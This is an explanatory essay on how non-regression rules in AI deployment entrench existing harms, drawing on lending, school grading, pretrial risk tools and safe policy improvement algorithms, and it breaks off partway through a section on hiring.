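# How the choice of status quo policy entrenches existing harms in AI deployment

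## What "no worse than current practice" means and what it leaves open

Before organisations replace one way of making decisions with an AI system, they often require that the new system do no worse than the old one. A bank compares a new credit model with the model it already runs, a hospital compares a diagnostic tool with what its doctors do today, and an online platform compares a new ranking algorithm with its current one. The existing way of deciding, whether people or software carry it out, is the status quo policy, or baseline. The proposed replacement is the candidate. A non-regression rule requires the candidate to be no worse than the baseline on some stated measure.

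A "no worse than current practice" rule protects people from bad replacements, but it also makes the current level of harm the standard for acceptable performance. If a bank's current model rejects creditworthy applicants from one group more often than from another, a new model with the same disparity will pass. The main alternative is an improvement mandate, which requires reducing a harm below its present level, or at least searching for a way to do so. A system can pass one kind of rule and fail the other, and much of the disagreement depends on details that the words "no worse" do not settle.

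### The rule as an inequality

A policy, in the sense common in statistics and machine learning, is any procedure that takes the facts of a case and yields a decision. A loan officer's habits are a policy, and so is a scoring formula with a cutoff. The value of a policy, written V, is the average result it produces over the cases it will meet, on whatever scale someone has picked: profit per applicant, correct diagnoses per hundred patients, minutes watched per user. The non-regression rule is then one line:

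V(candidate) ≥ V(baseline) − margin

The margin is the shortfall that the comparison still accepts as "no worse". With a margin of zero the candidate has to match or beat the baseline. People allow a positive margin because nobody observes V directly. They estimate it from a limited sample, and a candidate exactly as good as the baseline will come out slightly behind about half the time. A wider margin lets more of those through, along with more candidates that really are a little worse. (Some learning algorithms enforce the inequality themselves, by falling back on the baseline wherever their data are thin.)

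The rule is appealing partly because the current system has a track record. Staff know its mistakes and have built routines around them, while a new system that looks good on test data may fail in unfamiliar ways. The rule also puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the change, usually the party that knows most about the new system. Finally, it gives a clear test. A bank and its regulator may have no shared idea of what fair lending would look like and still agree that a new model should do no worse than the present one. But that agreement is easy to reach because they don't have to decide whether the present model is any good.

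Before anyone can run the comparison, someone has to make four choices on which the inequality is silent.

"No worse than current practice" leaves open which practice counts as the status quo. The choice can matter a great deal, as it did for England's school-leaving results in 2020. The pandemic made in-person A-level exams impossible, and the exams regulator, Ofqual, needed a substitute. It could have used either of two existing practices as its standard: the marks teachers predicted for their pupils, or the distribution of marks each school had achieved in the past. Ofqual thought the teachers' predictions were inflated, so it built an algorithm to match the schools' past results. The algorithm met that standard, but as Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell recount in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, it capped the marks of strong pupils at weak schools based on earlier pupils' results,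 and the loss fell disproportionately on poorer students and on Black, Asian and minority ethnic students. After a public outcry, the authorities raised marks in line with the teachers' predictions.

Someone also has to choose the outcome on which a system is compared with current practice. Developers often train and test a system on a stand-in that is easier to measure than the outcome they care about, such as a high credit score in place of repayment, or an arrest in place of a crime. A candidate system can be no worse than current practice on the stand-in but much worse on the outcome itself. The requirement also sets no limit on how much worse the system can be in ways the chosen measure leaves out.

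The standard also leaves open whose outcomes count. An average over everyone can hide a loss to a small group. For example, if group A makes up 90% of applicants and group B the other 10%, a one-point gain for A cancels a nine-point loss for B. The obvious fix is to set a separate floor for each group, so that V must be no lower than under current practice for A and for B separately. This fix has its own drawback, which the lending example below shows.

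The last choice is whether the baseline stays fixed or moves. With a fixed baseline, the total loss cannot exceed one margin, however many replacements follow, but improvements made since the baseline was set are not protected. If each adopted system becomes the next baseline, each comparison takes earlier improvements into account, but small losses can accumulate. Ten replacements that each use up a margin of 0.5% leave the value about 5% below where it started, even though each one passed as "no worse" than the last.

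### A lending example

A hypothetical bank has 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B. Its current model approves 600 from A and 400 from B. The bank is considering two replacement models.

| | Approved from A | Approved from B | Adverse impact ratio | Profit against incumbent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 600 | 400 | 0.67 | – |
| Candidate 1 | 580 | 500 | 0.86 | 0.5% lower |
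| Candidate 2 | 640 | 400 | 0.63 | 1% higher |

The adverse impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. For the incumbent, this is 40% divided by 60%, or 0.67. A ratio of 1 would mean equal approval rates.

If the bank adopts a profit floor with no margin, it will reject Candidate 1, which nearly closes the gap between the groups but earns half a percent less than the current policy, and accept Candidate 2, which widens the gap.

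The bank would still choose the candidate with the larger disparity if it protected applicants instead of profit. Suppose it requires that the number of approvals in each group not fall below its present level. Candidate 1 fails again because it approves 20 fewer people from A than the incumbent does. Candidate 2 passes again because it does not reduce approvals in either group.

This happens because each group's floor is set by that group's own past approvals. The floors protect A's 600 approvals as well as B's 400, so the gap can narrow only if the bank lends more. A model that approved 600 from A and 480 from B would pass, and would bring the ratio to 0.80. But if the bank has money for only 1,000 loans, the two floors use up all of it, and the rule allows only the present split.

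Other definitions of "no worse" change which candidates pass. Allowing profit to fall by 0.5% would let candidate 1 through, as would allowing approvals to fall by 20 under the group floors. A floor on the adverse impact ratio would reverse the original result, passing candidate 1 and failing candidate 2. A floor on total approvals would pass both, since candidate 1 makes 1,080 loans and candidate 2 makes 1,040, compared with the incumbent's 1,000.

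The order of events also matters if the baseline moves. Suppose the bank adopts candidate 2 as a "safe" step, and somebody proposes candidate 1 again a year later, with nothing else changed. Candidate 1, the fairer model, now looks like a bigger sacrifice because it falls 60 approvals short for group A instead of 20, and its profit shortfall has grown from 0.5% to about 1.5%.

None of this proves that the bank should choose candidate 1. Under that policy, twenty people from A would lose loans they would otherwise have had, and they may reasonably ask why. But the bank cannot answer them, or the 100 people from B who are affected the other way, by citing the non-regression rule, because the rule favors the incumbent policy only for having been in place first.

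### Treating the status quo as neutral

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known argument against this habit of mind, writing about constitutional law. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the US Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours, and the case became the emblem of a period in which the Court struck down a number of laws meant to protect workers. Sunstein's 1987 article *Lochner's Legacy*, as Bernstein (2003) summarises it in *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy*, traces the error to the Justices' choice of baseline rather than to judicial activism, the usual complaint. On this reading, the Justices took the market, as the common law had arranged it, to be part of nature and measured all state action against it, so they found redistributive laws unconstitutional. But the common law of property and contract was itself law, so leaving things as they were was also a decision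 by the state.

*The Partial Constitution* (Sunstein, 1993) widened the argument. It contends that constitutional law treats the status quo as neutral and any departure from it as partisan, and that this reasoning produces injustice where the status quo is neither neutral nor just. Sunstein calls this habit "status quo neutrality". Bennett's review essay, *Of Gnarled Pegs and Round Holes*, quotes the definition, which covers existing distributions of property, income, legal entitlements and even preferences. On this view, "respect for the status quo signals neutrality". Sunstein demands that government have reasons for leaving existing arrangements alone, just as it needs reasons for changing them, but does not conclude that those arrangements must go.

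The bank fits the pattern closely. Its 600 and 400 approvals resulted from a cutoff and variables that people chose, and from a history of wages and wealth that shaped the applications. Under the profit floor, whoever proposes candidate 1 has to defend losing half a percent of profit, while nobody has to defend keeping the approval ratio at 0.67.

Bernstein disputes the history, and his article calls three of Sunstein's claims demonstrably incorrect: that the Court took the common law to be natural, that it set out to preserve the existing distribution of wealth, and that it abandoned *Lochner* because it came to see its mistake about baselines. In *Reply*, Sunstein (2003) granted that his 1987 article was not legal history and praised Bernstein's work, but maintained that the Court did use common law baselines to question legislation. The dispute matters little here, because what the Justices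 believed in 1905 does not affect whether a comparison with current practice leaves that practice unexamined.

Bennett's objection is more serious. He points out that the book uses "status quo" in some places to mean common law property and in others to mean little more than widely held beliefs that Sunstein rejects, and that it never specifies what makes a reason good enough. This is a real problem for anyone who wants to turn the argument into a rule, because a bank examiner can check compliance with "no worse than last year" but not with "justify everything, including what you already do".

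Wachter and colleagues supply some of the missing precision for fairness metrics, the formulas researchers use to judge whether a model treats groups alike. They sort the metrics into two classes using the idea of a perfect classifier, a model that reproduces the labels in its data with zero error. A metric is bias-preserving if a perfect classifier always satisfies it, and bias-transforming if a perfect classifier can fail it. A model can therefore satisfy a bias-preserving metric while reproducing any bias in the labels. In practice, most bias-preserving metrics compare error rates between groups, and most bias-transforming metrics compare decision rates.

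In the lending example, suppose the labels are the incumbent's own past decisions on the 2,000 applicants. A model that copies all of them makes no errors in either group, so it satisfies equalized odds, which requires equal error rates across groups. But it approves 60% of A and 40% of B, so it fails demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates.

Suppose candidate 1 keeps all 400 of B's approvals, adds 100 more, and drops 20 of A's 600. By those labels, it wrongly rejects 3.3% of the approvable applicants in A and none in B, so it fails "equal opportunity", a metric that requires both groups to have the same rate of wrongful rejection. If candidate 2 keeps every existing approval and adds 40 for A, it wrongly rejects nobody and passes. A recognised fairness metric, applied correctly to the bank's own records, therefore leads to the same choice as the profit floor.

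Wachter and colleagues classify 13 of the 20 fairness metrics collected in a 2018 review as bias-preserving. Eleven qualify outright, and the other two qualify if a model can predict perfectly without explicitly using race, sex or another protected attribute. Wachter and colleagues argue that someone should decide whether the bias in the labels is acceptable before using such a metric, though they do not say these metrics are always wrong. They concede that a reader who sees no problem in existing inequality has no reason to object to preserving it. They also warn that relying on a bias-preserving metric where a significant and unjustified disparity is already on record may give claimants their initial evidence of discrimination under EU law. The deployer would then have to justify the disparity.

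Better metrics can help only so much. Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, distinguishes formal equality, which judges everyone by the same standard at the moment of decision, from substantive equality, which looks at the social conditions around the decision. A college that ranks all applicants by grades and test scores satisfies formal equality but still passes on the effects of unequal schooling. A non-regression rule is similarly narrow, since it compares two systems at a single decision point. Switching to candidate 1 is narrow too, because it changes who gets some of the approvals but not why the applications differed or what happens to the people the bank refuses.

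### The case for deference

Existing arrangements have some claim to respect, as Sunstein acknowledges. In a passage Bennett quotes at length, *The Partial Constitution* defends the protection of existing property because it lets people plan and invest, and gives them some independence from the whims of the state. Bennett adds that nobody's expectations are stable if every new proposal reopens everything already in place, but that nobody tracks the combined effect of many small intrusions if each proposal is considered separately. A bank that had to justify its whole credit policy from scratch at every model update would face the first problem, and the creeping 0.5% margin is a version of the second.

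In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, the philosopher Nebel argues that status quo bias, a preference for an option because it is the current one, is sometimes fully rational, though economists tend to regard it as simply a mistake. Nebel argues that one way to make sense of the bias is as a justified attachment to existing things of value.

Some of this carries over to the bank. A customer who has arranged a business around an open credit line has a settled expectation of keeping it, and a new model that cuts the line harms that customer in a way that a first refusal would not. An applicant from A who has never dealt with the bank has a much weaker claim to the incumbent's approval rate. Nebel's defence applies to existing things that are valuable, and a ratio of 0.67 does not seem to be one of them.

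The risk of error is more serious. The extra borrowers from B under candidate 1 are people the incumbent would have refused, so the bank has little or no evidence of how such people repay. This is the problem of selective labels, in which outcome data exist only for people the status quo policy selected. If the forecast is wrong, the change may hurt the people it was meant to help. Wachter and colleagues warn of this risk in their own preferred class of metrics. A lender who blindly enforced equal approval rates could end up lending to people who cannot repay, push more of them into bankruptcy and deepen the inequality.

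But candidate 2 also lends to at least 40 people whom the incumbent would have refused, and the bank is guessing about them too. Uncertainty is a good reason to try either model on a small scale first, but it does not justify going ahead with the model that has the higher forecast and rejecting the other.

Another advantage of the status quo is that regulators can observe it, for instance by checking the incumbent's approval rates against the bank's files. Alternatives are harder to measure. *Privilege Scores* (Bothmann, Boustani and colleagues, 2025) replaces the status quo with a "fair world" in which a protected attribute such as gender has no causal effect on the outcome. A person's privilege score is the model's prediction in the real world minus the prediction in the fair one. In the paper's fictional example, a mortgage applicant called Amina has a predicted repayment probability of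 0.3 in the real world and 0.97 in the fair world, so her score is −0.67. Nobody has data from the fair world, so the paper's main methods estimate it from a diagram of what causes what. If the diagram is wrong, the score may be too.

That makes current practice a useful baseline, but not an adequate goal. A bank can report how far each candidate is from the 0.67 ratio without accepting 0.67 as good enough, and the case for deference seems to support reporting that distance far better than it supports accepting the ratio.

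### The three steps of a disparate impact claim

American discrimination law offers a working example of a rule under which the incumbent can be called to account. Disparate impact is the legal term for a neutral-looking practice that disadvantages a protected group, whatever the intent behind it. In employment the governing statute is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The official summary of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 decision, sets out how a claim proceeds:

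1. The plaintiff makes an initial case that a practice has a disproportionately adverse effect on a protected group.
2. The employer may then defend the practice by showing that it is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an available alternative that has less disparate impact and serves the employer's legitimate needs.

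The alternative in the last step is a less discriminatory alternative, and arguments over what counts as one recur whenever this kind of law is applied to AI.

The bank's figures can illustrate these steps if we treat the bank as an employer and the credit model as a selection test. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's guidelines (EEOC, 2024) give a rule of thumb for the initial case. Federal enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The incumbent's ratio of 0.67 and candidate 2's 0.63 fall below that threshold, while candidate 1's 0.86 is above it. However, smaller gaps can count if they are statistically and practically significant, and larger ones may not if they rest on small numbers.

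The employer would then have to show that the test measures something the job needs. This requirement can apply to details as small as a pass mark. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, filed in a case against a Pennsylvania transit authority, concerned a cutoff score that had a disparate impact on the basis of sex.

If the employer got that far, the plaintiff would point to candidate 1, and the dispute would be about the half percent, specifically whether a practice that costs slightly more still serves the employer's legitimate needs. Under the EEOC guidelines, employers should choose the procedure with the lesser adverse impact where two are "substantially equally valid", which allows a small shortfall but doesn't specify how small. An employer who has to validate a test should also look into suitable alternatives as part of the study, a duty to search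 that a non-regression rule doesn't impose.

The law still does not impose a general duty to improve. Green describes disparate impact law as only partly an expression of substantive equality, and the guidelines support that description. The agencies will usually not investigate a hiring process with a ratio of 0.86, even if the employer could close the remaining gap for free. If the process as a whole shows no adverse impact, they will not normally examine its parts, except for a procedure that helps to perpetuate job assignments caused by earlier discrimination.

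Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to rescind the decades-old guidelines on inadvertent discrimination in hiring has gone to the White House for review. Rescission would remove the agencies' advice on ratios and alternatives, but not the three steps, which Congress wrote into the statute.

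## Learning algorithms that fall back on the existing policy

Some learning algorithms compare a new decision rule with the existing one while they are still learning the new rule, whereas a court hearing a disparate impact claim compares two practices that are already designed. In this approach, which researchers call safe policy improvement, the algorithm learns the new rule from records of the old one, with a statistical guarantee that the new rule is not worse. The guarantee usually includes a margin and a probability, as in "with 95% probability, at most 1% worse than the baseline".

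An algorithm that picks whichever action did best in the records will sometimes pick one that the baseline took only three times, with lucky results. Most work in this field deals with this problem by keeping to the baseline wherever there are too few records to trust. As a side effect, the new rule tends to keep refusing the groups that the baseline mostly refused, because there are few records of accepting them.

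### Copying the baseline when a count is too low

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, give a simple version, known as SPIBB. It starts from a fixed set of records, each holding a situation, the action the baseline took and the result. The algorithm then does the following:

1. It counts how often the baseline took each action in each type of situation.
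2. If the count for an action is below a threshold N, it gives that action exactly the probability the baseline gave it.
3. It gives all the remaining probability to whichever well-recorded action has the best estimated result.

Where one decision affects later ones, the algorithm re-estimates the results and repeats the last step until the policy stops changing. Laroche and colleagues prove that it does stop changing, and that the final policy is very probably either no worse than the baseline or worse by no more than a set margin. This margin is an allowance for estimation error minus the algorithm's estimate of its improvement. A larger N shrinks the allowance because every estimate then uses more data.

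A hypothetical bank has records of 10,000 applicants. Half are "thin-file" applicants, people with little credit history, who fall into 20 types of 250 each. The existing policy approves 2% of them. The other 5,000 also fall into 20 types of 250, and the existing policy approves 50% of those. Within each type, approval is close to random, for example because loan officers differ. The bank sets N at 50.

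| | Approvals per type | Refusals per type | Approval rate under the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin-file | 5 | 245 | Stays at 2% |
| Others | 125 | 125 | Anything from 0% to 100% |

Five approvals fall below the threshold of 50, so the algorithm copies the existing policy's 2% approval rate. It has plenty of data on refusals, but it can only assign refusal the remaining 98%. Even if all five borrowers in a thin-file type repaid, the approval rate for that type would stay at 2%.

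The algorithm is free to choose which of the other applicants to approve. Suppose it finds lending profitable in 12 of their 20 types and approves everyone in those 12 and nobody in the rest. Their approval rate rises from 50% to 60%, and the adverse impact ratio drops from 0.04 to 0.033. The bank expects to earn more and no thin-file applicant's chance of a loan has fallen, so the new policy satisfies both a non-regression rule on profit and a floor on each group's approvals.

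The threshold of 50 is a judgement call. Laroche and colleagues give a formula for how many records of each action are needed to drop the fallback safely. For 40 types and two actions, with 95% confidence and a margin of a tenth of the largest possible gain, the formula gives about 28,600 records per action per type. It covers long chains of decisions, so it requires far more records than a one-off loan decision needs. At that threshold the bank could not change its decisions for anyone. In practice Laroche and colleagues treat N as a setting to tune, large enough for safety and small enough to leave room for improvement.

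They also tried a looser variant, which can lower the probability of a rarely taken action but never raise it. This variant has no safety guarantee, but it did better than the original in most of their experiments and was also safer. For each test, they generated 100,000 random datasets and measured the average result and the average of the worst 1% of runs.

Thin-file applicants would do worse under the variant. Suppose a loan earns the bank 10 if the borrower repays and loses 100 if the borrower defaults. With a true default rate of 5%, the bank earns 4.5 per loan on average. But a single default among five loans makes a type look unprofitable, and the chance of at least one default is about 23%. So the algorithm would cut approvals to zero for four or five of the 20 types, even though all of them are worth lending to. If the bank then makes the new policy its baseline, the ceiling on approvals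 for those types is zero. It stays at zero because the bank never lends to them again and so gets no new evidence. Laroche and colleagues note that the variant's good results may not hold over repeated rounds of learning, where it may be better to keep trying the rare actions.

### Comparing both policies under the same conditions

SPIBB grew out of earlier work by Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016). *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* criticized existing methods for either adopting a new policy entirely or returning the baseline unchanged. The usual test was also stricter than necessary, because it compared the candidate's worst case with the baseline's best case.

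Suppose the incumbent policy earns 4 in a weak economy and 6 in a strong one, and a candidate earns 5 and 7. The candidate is better by 1 in either economy, but it fails the usual test because its worst result, 5, is below the incumbent's best, 6. The incumbent would also fail this test as a replacement for itself.

Petrik and colleagues compare the two policies under the same conditions instead. Write ρ(policy, ξ) for what a policy earns if the world works according to model ξ, where ξ can be any model that fits the data. The algorithm looks for the policy that achieves

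max over policies of [ min over ξ of ( ρ(policy, ξ) − ρ(baseline, ξ) ) ]

For each policy, the method finds the smallest lead over the baseline that the policy could turn out to have, then picks the policy whose smallest lead is largest. The baseline's lead over itself is zero, so the chosen policy's smallest lead is never negative. The candidate in the example has a lead of 1 and passes. The method can also combine policies situation by situation, using the new one where the model is accurate and the baseline elsewhere.

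An organisation that rules out randomised decisions, as many would for loans, can end up keeping its current policy even when a safe improvement is available. In an example from Petrik and colleagues, the baseline policy earns 2 in one possible world and 1 in another. One alternative earns 3 and 1, and a second earns 2 and 2. Neither guarantees an improvement, because each only ties with the baseline in one of the worlds. Choosing between them by coin toss earns 2.5 and 1.5 on average, which is better than the baseline in both.

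The exact calculation is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the problem grows. Petrik and colleagues therefore propose an approximation that treats the results of the baseline's own actions as known exactly, which is reasonable if the baseline has generated a lot of data. But Laroche and colleagues point out that if the baseline takes each action at least occasionally, the approximation treats every estimate as exact and the algorithm is no longer cautious. This would happen at the thin-file bank, where the algorithm would treat five loans per type as perfect knowledge. It would no longer hold thin-file applicants to their 2%, but only because it ignored the reason for the fallback.

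Petrik and colleagues also show that their policy never falls further short of the best possible one than the baseline does. A stronger guarantee requires the model to be accurate in the situations the best policy would lead to. If the best policy would lend to people the incumbent refused, those situations have the least data.

### Returning "no solution found"

Philip Thomas and colleagues presented Seldonian algorithms in *Science* in 2019. The user of such an algorithm defines limits on unwanted behaviour and sets a maximum probability of breaking each one. The algorithm uses part of the data to find a promising candidate and the rest to test whether the candidate keeps within the limits. If the test fails, the algorithm returns "no solution found" instead of the candidate.

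The limits can be set independently of the baseline. The bank discussed earlier, whose incumbent had an adverse impact ratio of 0.67, could require a ratio at least as high as the incumbent's, which is a non-regression rule, or a ratio of at least 0.8, which is an improvement mandate. If it chooses 0.8 and the algorithm finds no solution, the bank will keep using the incumbent unless it has planned for this, even though the incumbent would fail the same test.

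This failure is at least visible, because someone at the bank has to read the message and decide whether to collect more data, loosen the limit or stop using the old model. But a SPIBB policy that has copied the baseline for 20 types of applicant looks like any other finished policy unless somebody asks for a list of the copied entries.

Tests of this kind need a lot of data when the candidate differs sharply from the incumbent. Importance sampling, a common method, estimates how a new policy would have done by reweighting old results. If the incumbent approved 2% of one type of applicant and the candidate approves all of them, each old loan to that type counts 50 times, including any that defaulted. Laroche and colleagues note that such estimates vary a great deal, and that the data they require can grow exponentially with the number of decisions in a sequence. A candidate that began lending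 to people with thin credit files would probably fail, and an all-or-nothing test would also reject its improvements for other applicants.

### Using the margin to pay for experiments

Unlike the methods above, which all work from a fixed set of records, bandit algorithms collect new records as they run. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average payoffs and observes only the payoff of the option it chose. Its regret is the payoff it lost by not choosing the best option every time.

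Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, add a floor. They imagine a company called Zonlex that wants to try new content on its website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point along the way. The rule is

total reward up to round t ≥ (1 − α) × what the default would have earned up to round t, for every t

where α is the margin, here 0.1. The default option is the company's current website.

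Each round on the default gives the learner more room to experiment. Suppose the default yields a reward of 0.5 per round, and the learner's total must stay within 10% of what the default would have yielded. After nine rounds on the default, the learner has 4.5. If it then tries something new and gets nothing, its total is still 4.5, exactly 90% of the 5 that ten default rounds would have yielded. A 10% margin therefore requires nine default rounds for each experiment that might yield nothing, and a 1% margin requires 99. With a margin of zero, the room to experiment never grows, so the learner can never try anything that might do worse than the default.

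Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, scores each option by the highest average payoff consistent with the data. This favors options with few trials, because their range of possible payoffs is wide. The algorithm tries the highest-scoring option if the running total would stay above the floor even on pessimistic estimates. Otherwise it plays the default. For a thin-file type with five past loans, Conservative UCB treats uncertainty as a reason to lend more, whereas SPIBB treats it as a reason to copy the 2%.

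Keeping to the floor increases regret, by an amount that depends on the algorithm. The crudest approach is to play the default until the budget could absorb the worst that an ordinary bandit algorithm might do, and only then start learning. This multiplies the regret guarantee by roughly 1/(α × the default's payoff), which is 20 in the example. Conservative UCB adds a term to the guarantee instead of multiplying it, and Wu and colleagues prove that some added regret is unavoidable.

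Du, Wang and Huang (2021), in *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems*, list the minimum regret as the larger of K/α and √(KT), ignoring constant factors, where K is the number of alternatives, T the number of rounds and α the margin. With 10 alternatives and a 1% margin, K/α is 1,000. Over 10,000 rounds, √(KT) is only about 316, so the floor accounts for most of the minimum. Over a million rounds, √(KT) is about 3,160, which a learner with no floor would face anyway. In Du and colleagues' own algorithm, the extra regret from the floor does not grow with time, even though their floor applies to the reward actually received and not just to its expected value.

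For a system that will run for years, then, a floor with a small positive margin reduces overall performance only slightly, while a floor with no margin can prevent learning completely. This counts against treating a zero margin as simply the most careful setting.

The floor protects the company's total, though, without accounting for who is harmed by an experiment. Lending to someone who can't repay does more harm than showing a web page that nobody clicks on, but the formula doesn't include the harm to the borrower.

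### The Dane County risk tool

*Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) tests the fallback idea on the Public Safety Assessment, a risk tool that advises judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, on whether to release people before trial. The tool adds up points for factors such as pending charges and past violent convictions. A score of four or more flags the person as at risk of committing a new violent crime, which automatically triggers a recommendation of cash bail with maximum supervision.

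The data came from a randomised trial with 1,891 first-arrest cases before a single judge, who saw the tool's output in 948 of them. The trial randomised whether the judge saw the output, but the output itself followed a fixed rule that flags everyone with four points and nobody with three. The thin-file bank had at least five loans per type to learn from, but Dane County had no case in which the tool left a person with four points unflagged, so SPIBB would have copied the existing rule for everybody.

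Ben-Michael and colleagues extrapolated instead. At each point total, they compared violent crime in cases where the judge saw the tool with cases where the judge didn't. They assumed that the effect of a flag, or of no flag, can change only by a limited amount from one point total to the next. They set that limit by multiplying the largest jump in the data by a safety factor, 3 in their main illustration. This gave a range of possible effects for combinations that never occurred. For each possible threshold, they calculated the worst result within that range, at 80% confidence, and picked the threshold whose worst result was best.

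The calculation also depends on how many flags are considered as bad as one violent crime. A flag can do harm because it can lead to detention. Ben-Michael and colleagues regard this number as a matter for policymakers and the affected communities, so they report results for a range of values instead of choosing one.

If a violent crime is counted as up to 7 times as bad as a flag, the data support raising the threshold from 4 to at least 6, even with a safety factor of 10. A threshold of 6 cuts the number of flags by 95%. With a safety factor of 3, the algorithm keeps the higher threshold until a violent crime is counted as 13 times as bad as a flag, and from that point on it goes back to 4.

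Such a large change was possible because the flag seemed to achieve little. Showing the judge the tool's output had no meaningful effect on violent crime, except among people with the maximum of six points. Among people with five points, doing so raised cash bail decisions by more than 30 percentage points without a matching fall in violence. So even a method with a strong built-in preference for the existing rule showed that much of the rule was probably doing harm without any benefit.

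The data were informative only about a more lenient policy. Among unflagged people, the largest jump between neighbouring point totals was 1.6 percentage points, so their results provide a fair amount of information about what would happen if people with four or five points went unflagged. Among flagged people, the largest jump was 43.3 percentage points. Three times that is more than 100, so it sets no limit, and the data cannot show what would happen if people with fewer than four points were flagged.

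Most of the tool stayed the same. The scores for missing court and for new crime of any kind have six levels each, and the trial provided too little information to revise either. The overall release recommendation changed only if the analysts gave little weight to a violent crime and also set the required confidence low. One reason was that only three cases combined a cash bail recommendation with a new-crime score of 3. Ben-Michael and colleagues stress that weak evidence for changing a policy does not make the policy desirable.

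To judge whether 13 is a high weight to give an assault, they cite a survey by Stevenson and Mayson in which half the respondents rated being the victim of an assault as about as bad as between five days and six months in jail. If a flag counts as one month in jail, an assault has a weight between one-sixth and six, and any weight in that range favours changing the flag. But a flag is not a month in jail, so they accept that a higher weight may be right.

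A bigger weakness of "Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation" is that it assigns the cost to the tool's violence flag, even though the judge's decision sends someone to jail or sets the bail. The *Supplemental Appendix to "Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation"* assigns the cost to cash bail decisions instead. It finds no safe change to the flag at any confidence level above zero, because the tool's overall effects on the judge and on defendants were too small to estimate precisely.

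### "No recommendation" as the baseline

The trial's control group, in which the judge gets no recommendation, provides another possible baseline. Ben-Michael and colleagues use this group mainly to estimate the tool's effects, which are easier to extrapolate than crime rates because they tend to vary less from person to person. Researchers can also use the same data to evaluate the existing rule against this baseline.

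Changing the reference point alone doesn't change which threshold scores highest. The value of making no recommendation is a single number that the trial can estimate, and subtracting it from every candidate's score doesn't change their ranking. The new reference point does change the existing rule's score, which is zero by definition when the rule is its own baseline.

The existing rule flags everyone with five points. Flagging 100 of these people counts as a loss of 100 units, so if the flags prevent no violent crime, the rule scores −100 compared with making no recommendation. If preventing one violent crime is worth 5 units, the flags would have to prevent 20 to break even, or about 8 if it is worth 13 units. The trial found no meaningful reduction in violent crime in this group. But under the main assumptions, it could not rule out an average reduction of around 8 per 100 among the people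 who would lose their flags, which is why the threshold goes back to 4 when preventing a violent crime is worth 13 units.

At a price of 13, the outcome therefore depends on whether a county requires proof to remove a flag or to add one. If it requires proof to remove one, it will keep flagging people with four and five points, even though this trial offers little evidence to justify those flags.

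However, giving no recommendation is also a status quo. The judge then decides unaided, with whatever bias those decisions contain, and could still read the underlying risk factors in the case files.

### What it takes to release the fallback

The criticism that these algorithms entrench the status quo is partly right. They keep the existing policy where evidence is missing, but a bank or a county can often gather some of that evidence.

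The thin-file bank could reach the threshold of 50 approvals in several ways. It could pool its records over time, which would take ten batches of the same size at five approvals per type per batch. It could approve 20% of thin-file applicants in a single batch, which would require 900 extra loans. Or it could assume that similar types repay at similar rates and merge the 20 types into two groups of ten. Each group would already have 50 approvals, so the algorithm could revise the policy for both.

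More data of the same kind is enough for the bank because its existing policy sometimes approves thin-file applicants, but it would not be enough in Dane County. Ben-Michael and colleagues simulated a fixed rule with samples of 500 to 2,000 cases (*Supplemental Appendix*). The safe policy beat the baseline on average in every setting. Its shortfall against the best possible rule shrank as the sample grew but never reached zero, because a fixed rule leaves some combinations unseen however long it runs. Eliminating the shortfall would require a trial that varied the flags, and a county may have ethical objections to flagging people at random.

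Relying on assumptions is easier than running trials, but riskier. When Ben-Michael and colleagues let the algorithm reweight the individual risk factors, they assumed that the factors' effects add together without interacting. The algorithm then put less weight on past violent convictions and on whether the current offence was violent. When they allowed pairs of factors to interact, the algorithm found almost no safe changes. At any reasonable confidence level, it fell back on the existing rule as soon as a violent crime was counted as worse than a flag. A statistical test gave some sign of interactions among flagged people (p = 0.067), so the additive assumption may be false. In the simulations, a model that extrapolated with no allowance for unseen cases did far worse than the baseline, which is the kind of failure the fallback is meant to prevent.

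Much of the evidence is missing because of selective labels, so the algorithm often copies the old policy for the groups with the strongest complaint about it. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that "safe" here means safe by the standards of whoever sets the costs and benefits, with no guarantee for people who would weigh them differently.

Finally, the fallback depends on how the algorithm's designers choose to handle uncertainty. The Dane County method picks the policy with the best worst case. Ben-Michael and colleagues mention an alternative, minimax regret, which picks the policy whose greatest possible shortfall against the best policy is smallest. Suppose the bank knows only that loans to one type of thin-file applicant will either earn 4 or lose 6 each on average. Under the worst-case rule, the bank keeps its approval rate at 2% because any increase could lose money. Under minimax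 regret, approving nobody risks missing a gain of 4 per applicant, and approving everybody risks a loss of 6. The best compromise is to approve 40%, which caps the regret at 2.4 per applicant either way. With the same evidence, switching to minimax regret raises the approval rate from 2% to 40% because it counts missed gains as well as losses.

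## Hiring: human recruiters as the baseline and past hires as the data

An employer's records have the same gap as the bank's records on thin-file applicants. The employer finds out how people interview only if it interviews them, and how well they work only if it hires them. The status quo policy is usually to have a human recruiter skim each résumé and decide who gets an interview. Screening software typically learns from records of whom those recruiters selected.

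### What the records leave out

This gap is the problem of selective labels, and it affects both how a model learns and how an employer can test it. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a firm. Recruiters interview 50 of them and the firm hires 5, so the hiring yield (the share of interviewed applicants who are hired) is 10%. The firm then uses a screening model to select 50 people from the same 1,000 applications. Recruiters had interviewed 20 of those people, 4 of whom the firm had hired, but had not interviewed the other 30.

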